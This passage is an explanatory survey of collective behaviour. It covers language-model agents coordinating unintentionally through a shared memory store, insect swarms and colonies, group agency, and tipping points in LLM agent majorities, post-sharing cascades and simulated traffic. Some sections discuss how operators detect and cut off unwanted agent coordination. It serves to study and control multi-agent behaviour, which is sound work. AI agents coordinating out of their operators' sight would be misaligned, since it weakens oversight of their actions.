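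To confirm this, the researchers put both halves of the answer in the store before the agents started. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash then found and used them as readily as GPT-6 Astra did.

### Removing the sharing, then the second look

For the main control, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store and left the prompts and available operations unchanged. They counted a run as a joint success if both paired agents submitted the right answer. With GPT-6 Astra, joint success fell from 49 of 50 runs to none in the original system, and from 47 of 50 to none in a second system built by another researcher. The agents still saved their results in every run. They also used the store more than before, repeatedly listing and reading its contents, although the missing half never arrived.

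In a separate test, the researchers kept the store shared but removed the instruction to check the workspace again. In both systems, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50.

The step-by-step records explain this drop. Every paired agent listed the store at its first step, when the store was still empty, and its partner typically wrote one step later. With the instruction, 99 of 100 paired agents in the original system listed the store again after the partner had written, but without it none did. The agents also wrote less without the instruction. A paired agent saved a result in only 28 of 50 runs, down from all 50. Stigmergy needs both a trace and another agent that comes across it while it is there. Among termites, the second condition fails if the builders are too sparse, and here it failed because each agent looked only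 once, before its partner had written.

One agent's entry led to one read and then an answer. The entries did not build on one another as pheromone deposits do, so no majority grew and no choice became locked in. The experiment therefore shows language-model agents coordinating through traces, but not the positive feedback found in ant trails.

### How far the replication goes

The second researcher rebuilt the system from a written protocol, without seeing the original code or results. Before comparing outcomes, the two sides exchanged digital fingerprints of their files so that neither could alter them unnoticed. With the original prompts, most models behaved much as before. GPT-5.4 mini agents read one another's entries less often, in 7 of 28 usable runs compared with 26 of 49 before. GPT-5.4 could not be compared because invalid replies made 49 of its 50 runs unusable.

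The effect was weaker when the second researcher wrote new prompts. GPT-6 Astra agents still read another agent's entry in 41 of 50 runs, but only 13 runs ended in joint success. Some other drops had technical causes. All 50 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 failed because the program rejected replies with a few words before the command.

Both researchers belong to the same group, and one of them designed the original study and wrote the protocol for the replication. The replication is good evidence that the result does not come from a quirk in one program, but weaker evidence that it would hold for other tasks. The effect of the second look is less certain for models other than GPT-6 Astra. With GPT-5.4 mini, removing the instruction reduced reading from 33 of 50 runs to 11 in the original system but made no clear difference in the replication's system, where many runs were unusable.

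### Whether the agents meant to communicate

None of this establishes that an agent wrote its result for another to read. Abrahamsson and colleagues point out that GPT-6 Astra's paired agents wrote just as often when the store was private, which fits the idea that they were keeping notes for themselves. But the agents could not tell a private store from a shared one, so an agent writing for suspected readers would also have written equally often in both conditions.

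Of the 381 paired agents that read another's entry in the original system, 21 mentioned some other party, such as "another worker", in their recorded reasoning. None of the 100 that ran on GPT-6 Astra did, although it was the most successful model. Most agents seem to have looked up a quantity named in their task without considering who might have put it there. The task wording made this easy because it gave both agents the same two names for the missing numbers. The recorded reasoning may be incomplete, however. An experiment to test for intent would have to vary what the writing agent knows about its possible readers.

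### What an operator has to remove

The choice function counts crossings regardless of which ants made them. If, after 30 crossings of branch A and 20 of the other branch, an operator removed every ant that had walked on A, the next ant out of the nest would still take A with probability 0.61. Similarly, the agents in the run used the entries in the pre-filled store, though none of them had written those entries. Replacing agents therefore leaves the coordination unchanged unless the trace fades before the replacements arrive. Pheromone fades by itself, but a database entry stays until someone deletes it or it reaches a set expiry time.

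Clearing the medium works better. If someone wiped the bridge clean after the short branch had opened late, ants would again choose each branch with probability 0.5, and the short one would regain the advantage of faster trips. But clearing the medium once doesn't stop the ants from laying new trails. On a bridge with equal branches, they would soon lock in to one of them again, possibly the same one.

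Separation lasts longer, as the private stores showed, but it also ends coordination that the operator wants. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own store unless sharing is intended. When agents are meant to share a store, they recommend dividing it into named areas and recording who wrote each entry.

Such a record would let an operator see when one agent reads what another has written, as long as accidental reads are excluded. With the second researcher's prompts, GPT-5 nano agents seemed to coordinate in 17 of 50 runs. In most of these cases, an agent had saved something under a name such as "calc" or "temp" and then read back a value that another agent had since saved there. After the researchers excluded cases where an agent read an entry under a name it had used itself, only 2 of the 17 runs remained.

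Removing a trace also does more damage when the trace is part of the work. Someone can wipe an ant trail off a bridge and leave the bridge standing. Termites add soil to a pillar because of the soil already in it, so the only way to remove the trace is to take down the pillar.

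## How a group can pursue a goal that no member holds

A honeybee swarm looking for a home usually moves into the best site its scouts have found, although most of its bees have seen no site at all. A hive that loses some of its stored pollen collects more until the old level is restored, although no bee tracks the total. Both are collective goals. The swarm reaches its goal by choosing a site and the hive by regulating a quantity, and they resist outside interference in different ways.

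### How a swarm settles on one site

In spring, several thousand worker bees leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby, and several hundred of the oldest go out to scout for a new nest site. Most scouts visit only one site, according to the review *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. A scout's waggle dance shows the others where her site is, and she dances more intensely for a better site. The scouts she recruits inspect the site and then dance for it too, so support grows faster for good sites.

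This method can fail when two sites are equally good. If half the scouts dance for each, the swarm may never take off, or it may split in the air.

*Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and colleagues, 2012) reports that scouts also stop one another's dances. A scout follows a dancer for about three circuits of the dance, then gives a stop signal by butting her while vibrating for a fifth of a second. A single signal seldom has a visible effect, but the effects accumulate, and dancers stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the first signal.

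To find out which scouts stop which dancers, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural cavities and offered each two identical nest boxes. They painted scouts at one box pink and scouts at the other yellow, then followed individual dancers with a microphone. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own.

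The choice ends when support for one site reaches a *quorum*, the number of supporters at which other members commit to an option. Scouts then make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight. From that point, the painted scouts signalled dancers of both colours to stop, 210 times on their own side and 185 times on the other. Seeley and colleagues think that stopping both sides helps get all the scouts back to the cluster before it leaves.

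Two more swarms had only one box to consider. While they were choosing, 26 per cent of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66 per cent when there were two boxes. We would expect this difference if the signals mainly serve to suppress a rival.

### Why stopping the other side breaks a tie

*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives an equation for the process. Take two equally good sites, and let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to each and U the share committed to neither. In simplified notation,

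dA/dt = γU − λA + ρUA − σAB

Uncommitted scouts discover the site by themselves at rate γ, committed ones lose interest at rate λ, dancers recruit at rate ρ, and σ is the rate of stop signals between the two sides. The equation for B is the same with A and B exchanged. Subtracting it gives the change in A's lead:

d(A − B)/dt = (ρU − λ)(A − B)

A small lead grows if there are enough uncommitted scouts, U, to make ρU greater than λ. Stop signals don't appear in this condition because they remove the same number of bees from both sides, but they do increase U. Without them, an evenly split swarm settles with too few uncommitted scouts for any lead to grow, so the tie is permanent. If ρ is greater than λ, the tie becomes unstable once the strength of stop signalling, σ, exceeds 4γλρ/(ρ − λ)².

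Suppose 40 scouts favour A, 30 favour B, and stop signals silence three on each side. If the remaining 37 and 27 recruit the six silenced scouts in proportion to their numbers, A gets about 3.5 of them and B about 2.5, so A's lead grows from 10 to about 11. If scouts had stopped dancers indiscriminately, A would have lost more bees than B and its lead would have shrunk.

The models that Seeley and colleagues analysed behave in the same way. The swarm stays deadlocked if signals are indiscriminate, or if they are aimed at the other side but are too rare. When signals aimed at the other side exceed a critical rate, the swarm picks at random between two equal sites, and is expected to settle on the better site if the difference is large enough. Models of decisions in primate brains also have groups of neurons that inhibit one another.

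A scout can do all this without knowing that the swarm is divided. She reacts to a dance for a site other than her own. *Hive Minded*, a study of foraging bees, found that the bees giving stop signals probably did not know first-hand that the food outside had changed.

### Colonies and single ants on the same test

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* can choose a nest alone or as a colony, so experimenters can give individual ants and colonies the same test. In a colony, a scout leads nestmates to a site one at a time, and the poorer the site, the longer she waits before recruiting. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* describes how the scouts switch to carrying nestmates, which is faster, once enough of them are recruiting to one site. An ant can compare two nests, but the colony's choice does not depend on any ant doing so. *A Simple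 Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* argues that ants need only accept a nest that is good enough and recruit to it, or reject it and keep searching.

In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2012) offered colonies and isolated ants a choice of either two nests or eight, half of them unsuitable. Lone ants had little trouble with two, but with eight they chose a good nest only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, according to Science News. Inside Science reported that colonies chose well about 90 per cent of the time in both tests. A lone ant had to visit many nests, whereas each ant in a colony visited only one or two, and the colony combined their findings through recruitment.

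Colonies are also harder to mislead with a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar but better one look attractive. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes 26 colonies that divided about equally between two nests. Adding a worse version of one nest did not change their preferences. Decoys do mislead lone ants, according to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*. An ant that has seen only one nest has nothing to compare it with, so a decoy can hardly distort her judgement.

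The advantage disappears when the choice is easy. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) varied how much two nests differed in quality. One nest was always dark, which these ants like, and the researchers adjusted the brightness of the other (National Geographic, *Madness of crowds*). Colonies did better than lone ants when the difference was small and worse when it was large. In the researchers' model, positive feedback amplifies small differences but also early mistakes. A lone ant that has seen both a dark nest and a brightly lit one takes the dark one, while a colony may already have started recruiting to the bright one.

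A quorum depends on how many members support an option, not on why they support it, so an outsider can try to add supporters, as experimenters have done by placing robots among insects. Once the quorum has settled the decision, however, adding supporters can no longer change it.

### Pollen and honey

A honeybee colony must continually match the pollen it collects to the pollen it uses, because it uses about 75 kg a year but stores only about 1 kg at a time. In one experiment, colonies with low pollen stores brought in pollen 54 per cent faster than colonies with high stores. About four fifths of the difference came from individual foragers being more active and carrying larger loads. The rest came from a larger share of foragers collecting pollen. Within 16 days, pollen stores in both groups of colonies had returned to their level before the experiment.

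A forager does not have to inspect the colony's pollen stores to respond to them. Camazine, Crailsheim and colleagues (1998), in *Protein trophallaxis and the regulation of pollen foraging by honey bees*, studied a possible indirect signal, the protein that nurse bees pass to foragers mouth to mouth. Nurses eat the pollen, so a forager could estimate how much is stored from the food they give it.

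When a beekeeper takes pollen from a hive, the colony responds by replacing it, but it may not do the same for honey. Clarence Collison, writing for beekeepers, describes an experiment in which colonies did not collect more nectar when their honey stores were low, and individual foragers did not change their pace or their loads. A hive can hold up to 25 kg of honey, and more is useful as long as there is room. Whether a colony regulates a particular quantity therefore has to be established separately for each one.

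### A set point that no worker has

The threshold model shows how a colony can return to a level that is not recorded in any of its members. Suppose that all workers have the same threshold θ for feeding larvae. As before, hunger holds steady when the share of workers feeding them is x = δ/α. Since the workers are identical, x is also the probability that any one of them is at work:

sⁿ / (sⁿ + θⁿ) = x

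Solving for s gives the set point:

s* = θ·(x/(1 − x))^(1/n)

Suppose the stimulus from hungry larvae grows at a rate δ of 0.25, and feeding would reduce it at a rate α of 1 if every worker took part. The stimulus then holds steady when a fraction x of 0.25 of the workers are feeding. If each worker has a threshold θ of 10 and a response steepness n of 2, this happens at a stimulus s* of 10 × √(1/3), or 5.77. If the stimulus rises to 8, each worker feeds larvae with probability 0.39, which is more than the 0.25 needed, and the stimulus falls. If it drops to 4, the probability is 0.14 and the stimulus rises. On average it returns to 5.77 from either side. This set point is not a property of any worker, because it depends not only on each worker's threshold of 10 but also on how quickly larvae get hungry and how well the workers feed them.

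If an outsider removes workers from a colony of 100, N in the model stays at 100 because the brood still needs the same amount of food.

| Intervention | Share of remaining workers active | Work done by the colony per step | Set point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.25 | 5.77 |
| Outsider does 0.10 of the work per step | 15% | 0.15 | 4.20 |
| Half the workers removed | 50% | 0.25 | 10 |
| Three quarters removed | 100% needed, never reached | Always below 0.25 | None |
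| All thresholds doubled | 25% | 0.25 | 11.55 |

If an outsider helps by doing two fifths of the feeding, the colony does exactly that much less, and the total stays at 0.25. The larvae are still less hungry than before, because keeping 15 ants working takes a lower stimulus than keeping 25 working. Measuring only the total feeding would miss this benefit. If the outsider instead takes away enough food to add 0.10 to the stimulus at each step, 35 ants work and the set point rises to 7.34.

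After half the workers are removed, 25 of the remaining 50 still feed the larvae, the same number as before, but it takes a stimulus of 10 to keep that many at work. The colony makes up for every loss of labour until only 25 ants are left, and the only warning is that the larvae get hungrier. Those 25 ants cannot keep up, and hunger keeps rising.

The colony does not resist a doubling of the ants' thresholds. The same number of ants work as before, but at twice the stimulus, and the colony now maintains this higher level. If someone feeds the larvae until the stimulus falls back to 5.77, the colony lets them get hungry again until the stimulus returns to 11.55.

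### Why identical workers can regulate badly

The exponent n determines how far the set point moves when the workload changes. With n at 10 instead of 2, the outsider's help would lower the set point from 8.96 to 8.41, a fall of 6 per cent instead of 27. A steep response therefore keeps the stimulus steadier, but it can make the group overshoot when the work takes time to have an effect. If every bee in a hive started fanning at the same temperature, they would all start at once, cool the brood too far and then all stop at once.

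Real hives avoid this partly because their bees differ. A queen mates with many males, so her workers have different fathers. *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (Jones and colleagues, 2004) compared such colonies with colonies in which all workers had the same father. Brood temperature tended to be steadier in the mixed colonies, in part because the workers had inherited different temperature thresholds, which kept the colony from overreacting. *Modelling the role of intracolonial genetic diversity on regulation of brood temperature* (Graham, Myerscough and Jones) reported similar patterns in simulations. A breeder could therefore disturb the nest's temperature by changing how the thresholds are distributed across the colony, even if the average threshold stayed the same.

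### What happens when workers disappear

*Pheidole* ants have two kinds of worker. Small "minors" do most of the work, and large-headed "majors" do rather little. Colonies normally have 3 to 20 minors for every major, depending on the species. In an experiment with three species, reducing this ratio to below one to one made the majors 15 to 30 times as active, and they performed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many kinds of task. The change took less than an hour, and it reversed about as quickly when the minors came back. The majors made up at least 75 per cent of the missing minors' activity, enough for the queen to go on laying and for larvae to grow into adults.

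The threshold model fits these results if majors have high thresholds for minors' tasks. In a later experiment, however, majors near the brood actively avoided minors and avoided other majors much less. A major may therefore start nursing because no minors are nearby, whether or not the larvae have become hungrier.

Regulation can also work without threshold curves. Schmickl and Karsai (2014), in *Sting, Carry and Stock*, modelled a hunting ant, *Ectatomma ruidum*, in which some workers sting prey and others carry the corpses home. When corpses pile up, more ants carry and fewer sting, which reduces the pile. Each ant responds only to the amount of food around it, yet the colony adjusts when the supply of prey changes. The fact that a colony compensates for a loss is therefore weak evidence of how it does so. An operator would need to know the mechanism to choose an intervention, because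 adding corpses would change how many ants sting and carry in this model, while adding minors would affect a major that avoids them.

The majors were held in reserve, though they already had some tasks. Many colonies also contain workers that do almost nothing. In *Who needs ‘lazy’ workers?*, Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017) filmed 20 colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus*, averaging 65 workers each. They removed a fifth of the workers and filmed again one and two weeks later. Depending on the colony, they took the most active ants, the least active ones or a random selection.

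Colonies that lost their most active ants returned to their earlier average level of activity within a week. Many of the new hard workers had previously been idle or wandered around the nest without a task. When colonies lost their least active ants, no others took their place, and the colonies were still less idle two weeks later.

The threshold model predicts this difference. When a nurse is removed, larvae go hungry and their hunger prompts other ants to work, but removing an idle ant increases no stimulus. Losing idle ants still leaves the colony less able to withstand further losses. In the worked example, removing 50 ants that happened to be resting would not reduce feeding in the long run, but it would lower the number of additional ants the colony could survive losing from almost 75 to fewer than 25.

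The colonies seem to have restored the amount of activity per ant rather than the total, which is what the model gives if demand shrinks with the colony. Before the removal, workers spent on average about 18 per cent of their time on active tasks, and the most active fifth spent 42 per cent. Taking that fifth away should have left an average of about 12 per cent. The remaining ants went back up to roughly 18 per cent, but restoring the old total with a fifth fewer ants would have required about 22 per cent. This treatment had only five colonies and three five-minute films per period, so a moderate difference would have been easy to miss. "Active" tasks also included grooming and eating, which naturally decline when there are fewer ants.

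Charbonneau and colleagues do not know which mechanism put the idle ants to work, and they point out that earlier tests in other species had failed to support the reserve idea. In some of those tests, workers already doing a job did more of it, and in others the colony did not adjust. *Lazy workers are necessary for long-term sustainability in insect societies* provides supporting evidence from undisturbed colonies, where the least active tenth of the workers did more while the most active tenth were resting.

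### Whether a set point is a goal

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave the classic argument for understanding purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between its present state and a target. Wiener and Bigelow had worked during the Second World War on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to this view of purpose. The view became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

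In the cybernetic account, a system with a goal need not be a single body. In 1947 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the Homeostat, a machine made of four connected units. According to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, the units adjusted the currents between them until the whole machine could resist disturbances. If the Homeostat has a goal, it belongs to the four units together. By the same reasoning, a beehive has the goal of keeping a certain amount of pollen.

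One objection is that a set point may be just an equilibrium described as a purpose. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, and nobody thinks it is trying to. The philosopher Richard Taylor discussed the 1943 essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, and the argument over what its definition covers has continued since. Work on idle ants gives the objection some support. *Explaining workers’ inactivity in social colonies from first principles* describes a model colony that loses a fifth of its active workers and soon returns to the old proportions. It recovers because its steady state is stable against disturbances that are not too large, and calling that state a "goal" would add nothing to the explanation.

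A marble has only one way back, whereas in a colony that loses its nurses, other ants take over feeding the larvae. That difference is what matters to anyone trying to stop the feeding, but it does not refute the objection, because the threshold equations produce the same flexibility without containing any purpose.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require more than a stable state. Their book *Group Agency* (2011) is about groups such as companies, governments and churches. Pauer-Studer (2014) summarises their account as functionalist, meaning that an agent is anything that can turn representational states, which depict how things are, and motivational states, which specify how things should be, into actions. A group does not need a brain or feelings of its own to have either kind of state.

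The swarm meets this test better than the colony in the threshold model does. The number of scouts dancing for each site depends on the site's quality and determines where the swarm flies, so it works much like a representation of the options. The decoy experiments suggest that an ant colony's preferences are also consistent, as an agent's should be. It is hard to find a motivational state in the threshold model, because the stimulus is the larvae's actual hunger and nothing in the colony specifies how hungry they should be.

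Other philosophers would also deny that the swarm is a group agent. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* argues that a group thinks only if it has states that are about something in their own right, not merely because an observer interprets them that way. It denies that groups have such states. On another strict account, a group agent must be able to make and keep commitments, and its members must knowingly go along with whoever speaks for it. Bees meet neither condition. The dispute extends to human groups, and Spiegel (2026) still asks in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* whether groups really exist.

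Some of this disagreement is about words, but experiments could settle part of it. A room thermostat stores its target. If someone leaves a small heater on in the room, the thermostat runs the boiler less and the temperature stays about the same. The threshold colony stores no target, so steady help moves its larvae from 5.77 to 4.20 while the help lasts. The pollen experiments changed the colonies' pollen stores and then let them recover, which both kinds of system can do. Adding a little pollen every day would tell them apart. If the pollen stores settled at a higher level, the colony would be behaving like the threshold model. If they stayed at the old level, something in the hive would have to be tracking the error, and biologists could look for it.

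## Why behaviour changes abruptly with size, density and influence

Some of the collectives described so far have a *tipping point*, a size, density or strength of influence at which the collective's behaviour changes abruptly even though its members behave almost the same on either side. Termites build pillars only above a critical density, and a swarm divided between two equally good nest sites breaks the tie only if its scouts send enough stop signals.

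Abrupt changes in behaviour are usually caused by feedback. Suppose one agent's change of behaviour leads on average to g further changes, each of which leads to g more. If g is 0.5, a single change produces 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 changes. The total is 10 if g is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Once g passes 1, the chain can keep growing until it runs short of agents to change. A group where g is 0.99 and a group where it is 1.01 can therefore end up in very different states, even though an agent from one is hard to tell from an agent from the other.

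### A flock with one rule

Reynolds's boids follow three rules. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues (1995), in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, simulated a flock that had only alignment. Their particles move at constant speed in a square whose opposite edges join up. At each step, a particle takes the average direction of all particles within a distance of 1, including itself, and adds a random error:

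θ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ + Δθ

The error Δθ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −η/2 and η/2, so η is the strength of the noise. At η = 2π the direction is completely random.

To measure alignment, the researchers added up the particles' velocities as arrows and divided the length of the result by the length it would have if every particle flew the same way. A value of 1 means perfect alignment, and random directions in a large group give nearly 0. If three particles fly north and one flies south, the value is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

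With weak noise (η = 0.1), 300 particles formed separate groups heading in different directions in a square with sides of 25, but all flew the same way in a square with sides of 5. The rule and the noise were identical, but a randomly placed particle has about 1.5 others within range in the large square and about 38 in the small one.

Noise also has a critical value. Vicsek and colleagues estimated that, at a density of 0.4 particles per unit of area, a very large system becomes ordered when the noise η falls below about 2.9, which still allows errors of up to 83 degrees either way. Below that value, alignment grows roughly as the 0.45th power of the distance from it, so it rises steeply at first. At 1 per cent below the critical noise, the flock already has about a third of the alignment it has at 10 per cent below.

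Physicists have argued about whether the change is continuous, as Vicsek and colleagues thought, or a jump. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) reports simulations in which it stayed continuous with up to 131,044 particles. *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) describes a later view, that the change resembles a gas condensing into a liquid and shows hysteresis, meaning that the state depends on what came before. A flock with hysteresis stays together in more noise than it could have formed in, so anyone trying to scatter it would have to push conditions well past the point at which it formed.

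Young desert locusts, which march on the ground before they can fly, show the effect of density in real animals. In 2006 Jerome Buhl and colleagues put groups of different sizes into a ring-shaped arena, where they could march only clockwise or anticlockwise. Sparse groups had no common direction. At intermediate densities the locusts marched together for long periods but sometimes all reversed without any outside trigger. Dense groups soon chose a direction and kept it. One reason is that a reversal needs many locusts to turn by chance at about the same time, which is less likely in a larger group.

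### A preference for company that is too weak

*A Markov Chain Algorithm for Compression in Self-Organizing Particle Systems* (Cannon, Daymude and colleagues, 2016) proved how one very simple collective behaves on either side of a tipping point. Simulations can only suggest where such a point lies. The particles sit on a triangular grid, so each has up to six neighbours. They have no compass, no leader and no estimate of their total number.

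A particle repeatedly considers moving to a neighbouring empty space. It may not make a move that would split the group or create a hole. Otherwise it moves with probability

min(1, λ^(e′ − e))

where e is its present number of neighbours and e′ the number it would have after moving. If λ is 4, a particle always accepts a move that gains neighbours, but it moves from three neighbours to one with probability 4⁻², or 1/16. If λ is 2, that probability is 1/4. Any λ above 1 means that particles prefer company.

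Cannon and colleagues proved that if λ is greater than 2 + √2, about 3.41, the group ends up compact, with a perimeter no more than a constant multiple of the shortest possible. If λ is below 2.17, the group ends up spread out, with a perimeter of at least a constant fraction of the longest possible. In both cases the probability of an exception shrinks exponentially as the number of particles grows. The proofs do not cover values of λ between 2.17 and 2 + √2.

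When λ is 2, the group spreads out even though every particle is biased towards having neighbours. In the long run, the probability of any particular arrangement is proportional to λ raised to the number of adjacent pairs in it. A compact arrangement has more adjacent pairs than a straggling one, so it is individually more likely. But there are vastly more straggling arrangements, and the bias is too weak to make up for their number.

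The difference between compact and spread-out groups is also easier to see when the group is large. The shortest possible perimeter grows in proportion to the square root of the number of particles, while the longest grows in proportion to the number of particles. With 100 times as many particles, a compact group's perimeter is about 10 times as long and a spread-out group's is about 100 times as long.

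### Agents that follow the majority

Groups of language-model agents can have a tipping point of the same mathematical form as a magnet's. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave groups of agents a choice between two options with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z". Each group started evenly divided. Randomly picked agents, one at a time, saw a list of all the others with their current choices and then stated their own.

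Let m be the lead of one option, as a share of the group, so that a split of 60 to 40 gives m = 0.2. For nearly all the models tested, the probability of choosing that option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The "majority force" β measures how strongly an agent follows the others. When a group is split 60 to 40, an agent with β = 0.5 picks the leading option with probability 0.55, so the lead tends to shrink to 55 to 45. With β = 2, the probability is 0.69 and the lead grows. The tipping point between shrinking and growing leads is β = 1.

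This is a mean-field model, in which each agent responds to the average state of the others instead of to particular individuals. It also explains why agreement is harder to reach in large groups. With β = 2, about 98 per cent of the group settles on one state and 2 per cent on the other. In a group of 20, that is less than one dissenter on average, and any who remains soon switches by chance. In a group of 1,000, about 21 dissenters would all have to switch at nearly the same time. To reach unanimity within a reasonable time, β has to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size, which is 1.5 for 20 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

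For most models, β also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. When they let 150 Llama agents split whenever they failed to agree, the group broke up over several rounds into smaller groups that stayed together.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and the limit does not seem to be general. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the majority force stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents in three newer models, including GPT-5 mini. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement with six models and found no critical size for Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. All six models followed a strong majority at any group size, but GPT-4o and two others responded more weakly to a narrow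 majority in a long list. When Itkin added the totals to GPT-4o's prompt, its limit disappeared.

Itkin concludes that the limit comes from reading the list. That may be too simple, since GPT-4o could identify the more common option in a long list when that was the only question. It seems to have had trouble using the count when asked for its own choice. The limit also depends on how consensus is defined. Itkin counts a lasting lopsided majority, which needs only β > 1, as consensus, and so finds no limit for a DeepSeek model with a steady β of about 1.9. By De Marzo and colleagues' standard of unanimity, the same model would begin to have difficulty at about 45 agents.

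### A thousand agents and four posts

In these experiments every agent saw all the others. On a social network, agents see only their own contacts, and some have many more than others. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated 1,000 agents deciding whether to share a political post, all running on mistral:7b, a small open model. The prompt described the agent as a social media user trying to maximise engagement, gave the text of the post, and stated how many of the accounts the agent followed supported the post. The agent answered yes or no.

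At the start, a randomly chosen fraction of the agents, called the seed, had already shared the post. Nobody could withdraw a post, so the seed acted as a committed minority, a group that keeps to one choice whatever the others do. Each other agent decided whether to share only once at least one of its contacts had shared, and decided again each time more of them did. The cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.

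The researchers used three types of network. Two were random, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with five. The third had an average of nearly six, but most agents had only three to five and a few hubs had more than 100. Baumann and Starnini used measurements of single agents to predict the seed needed for a post to reach half the agents, and the table gives their predictions.

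| Post | Random, 2 contacts | Random, 5 contacts | With hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | Over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

In the full simulations, the seed needed to trigger a large cascade ranged from 5.9 to 20.6 per cent on the five-contact network and from 5.6 to 14.7 per cent on the network with hubs, close to the predictions. On both networks, the cascade stayed small until the seed reached the tipping point, then jumped to most of the network. On the sparse network, only the gun post jumped, while the other three spread gradually as the seed grew.

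The gun post spread differently because agents with few contacts often shared it after only one contact had. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared the post, did so with probability 0.82, compared with at most 0.23 for the other posts. On the sparse network, each new sharer of the gun post therefore led to an average of 0.79 more, counting only contacts for whom one sharer was enough. The other posts averaged between 0.03 and 0.33. An average of 0.79 is not quite enough for a cascade to start from almost nothing, but it is enough when there is a small seed.

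#### Why the fraction is not enough

Baumann and Starnini measured f(m,k), the probability that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of post, m and k, with k ranging up to 155. The probability depended on the number of contacts as well as the fraction who had shared. An agent that saw 2 sharers out of 10 shared with a probability of at most 0.01, while one that saw 20 out of 100 shared with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. With 20 contacts, an agent became more likely than not to share when about 30 per cent of them had shared; with 152 contacts, the threshold was about 10 per cent.

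A raw count does not work either. When the researchers gave every agent the response measured with 155 contacts and applied it by fraction, every post spread throughout every network from a seed of 0.5 per cent. When they applied it by count, the posts hardly spread beyond the seed, because an agent with four contacts can never see 20 sharers.

Averaging the responses with equal weight for each number of contacts also failed. On the network with hubs, agents with ten or more contacts made up 11 per cent of the population but 94 per cent of the weight in the average. The average was therefore close to a hub's response, and it predicted that a seed of 1 per cent or less would set off every post. Weighting by how many agents had each number of contacts reduced the error on average but did not remove it.

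#### From one agent to the whole network

An agent may get several chances to share, so the prediction starts from the probability that it has said yes at least once by the time m contacts have shared:

F(m,k) = 1 − [1 − f(1,k)] × [1 − f(2,k)] × … × [1 − f(m,k)]

For example, if the probabilities at the first three exposures were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, F would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.96.

The next step is to find q, the probability that a contact is sharing. The calculation starts with q at zero, uses F and the seed to work out the fraction of agents that would share, and takes that as the new q, repeating until q stops changing. Below the tipping point, q settles at a low value. At the tipping point, that low value is no longer a solution, and q climbs to a much higher one. Once f is known, the calculation can be run for any network whose numbers of contacts are all within the measured range,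 without querying the language model again.

The predictions followed the full simulations closely, although the police post and, to a lesser extent, the milder migration post spread slightly earlier than predicted. Baumann and Starnini point out that close agreement was to be expected, because their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so f described them completely. More informatively, the predictions failed badly when they left out the number of contacts.

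The study covers one small model, one prompt and four posts, and the researchers did not test whether rewording the gun post would change its effect. Closed circles of friends make this kind of calculation less accurate, and the study's artificial networks have fewer of them than real networks do. An agent with a memory or a detailed persona would respond to more than m and k, and researchers would have to measure those effects too.

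### Drivers on a ring

Traffic on a crowded road can suddenly jam without any obstacle. In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive round a 230-metre circular track at about 30 km/h, and stop-and-go waves formed by themselves. Qi and Guan (2026), who describe this experiment in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, simulated the same track with cars whose speed a language model, GLM-4-Flash, adjusted every half second. A separate program prevented collisions.

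Twenty-two cars driven by a standard traffic formula settled at a steady 28 km/h. Twenty-two language-model drivers averaged 20 km/h and produced waves like those of the human drivers. In mixed traffic, the number of language-model drivers needed to cause a jam fell as density rose. With 10 cars on the track and gaps of 18.5 metres, traffic kept flowing even when the language model drove all of them. A jam took about 11 language-model drivers among 14 cars, about 9 among 18, and only 5 among 22, where the gaps were 6 metres.

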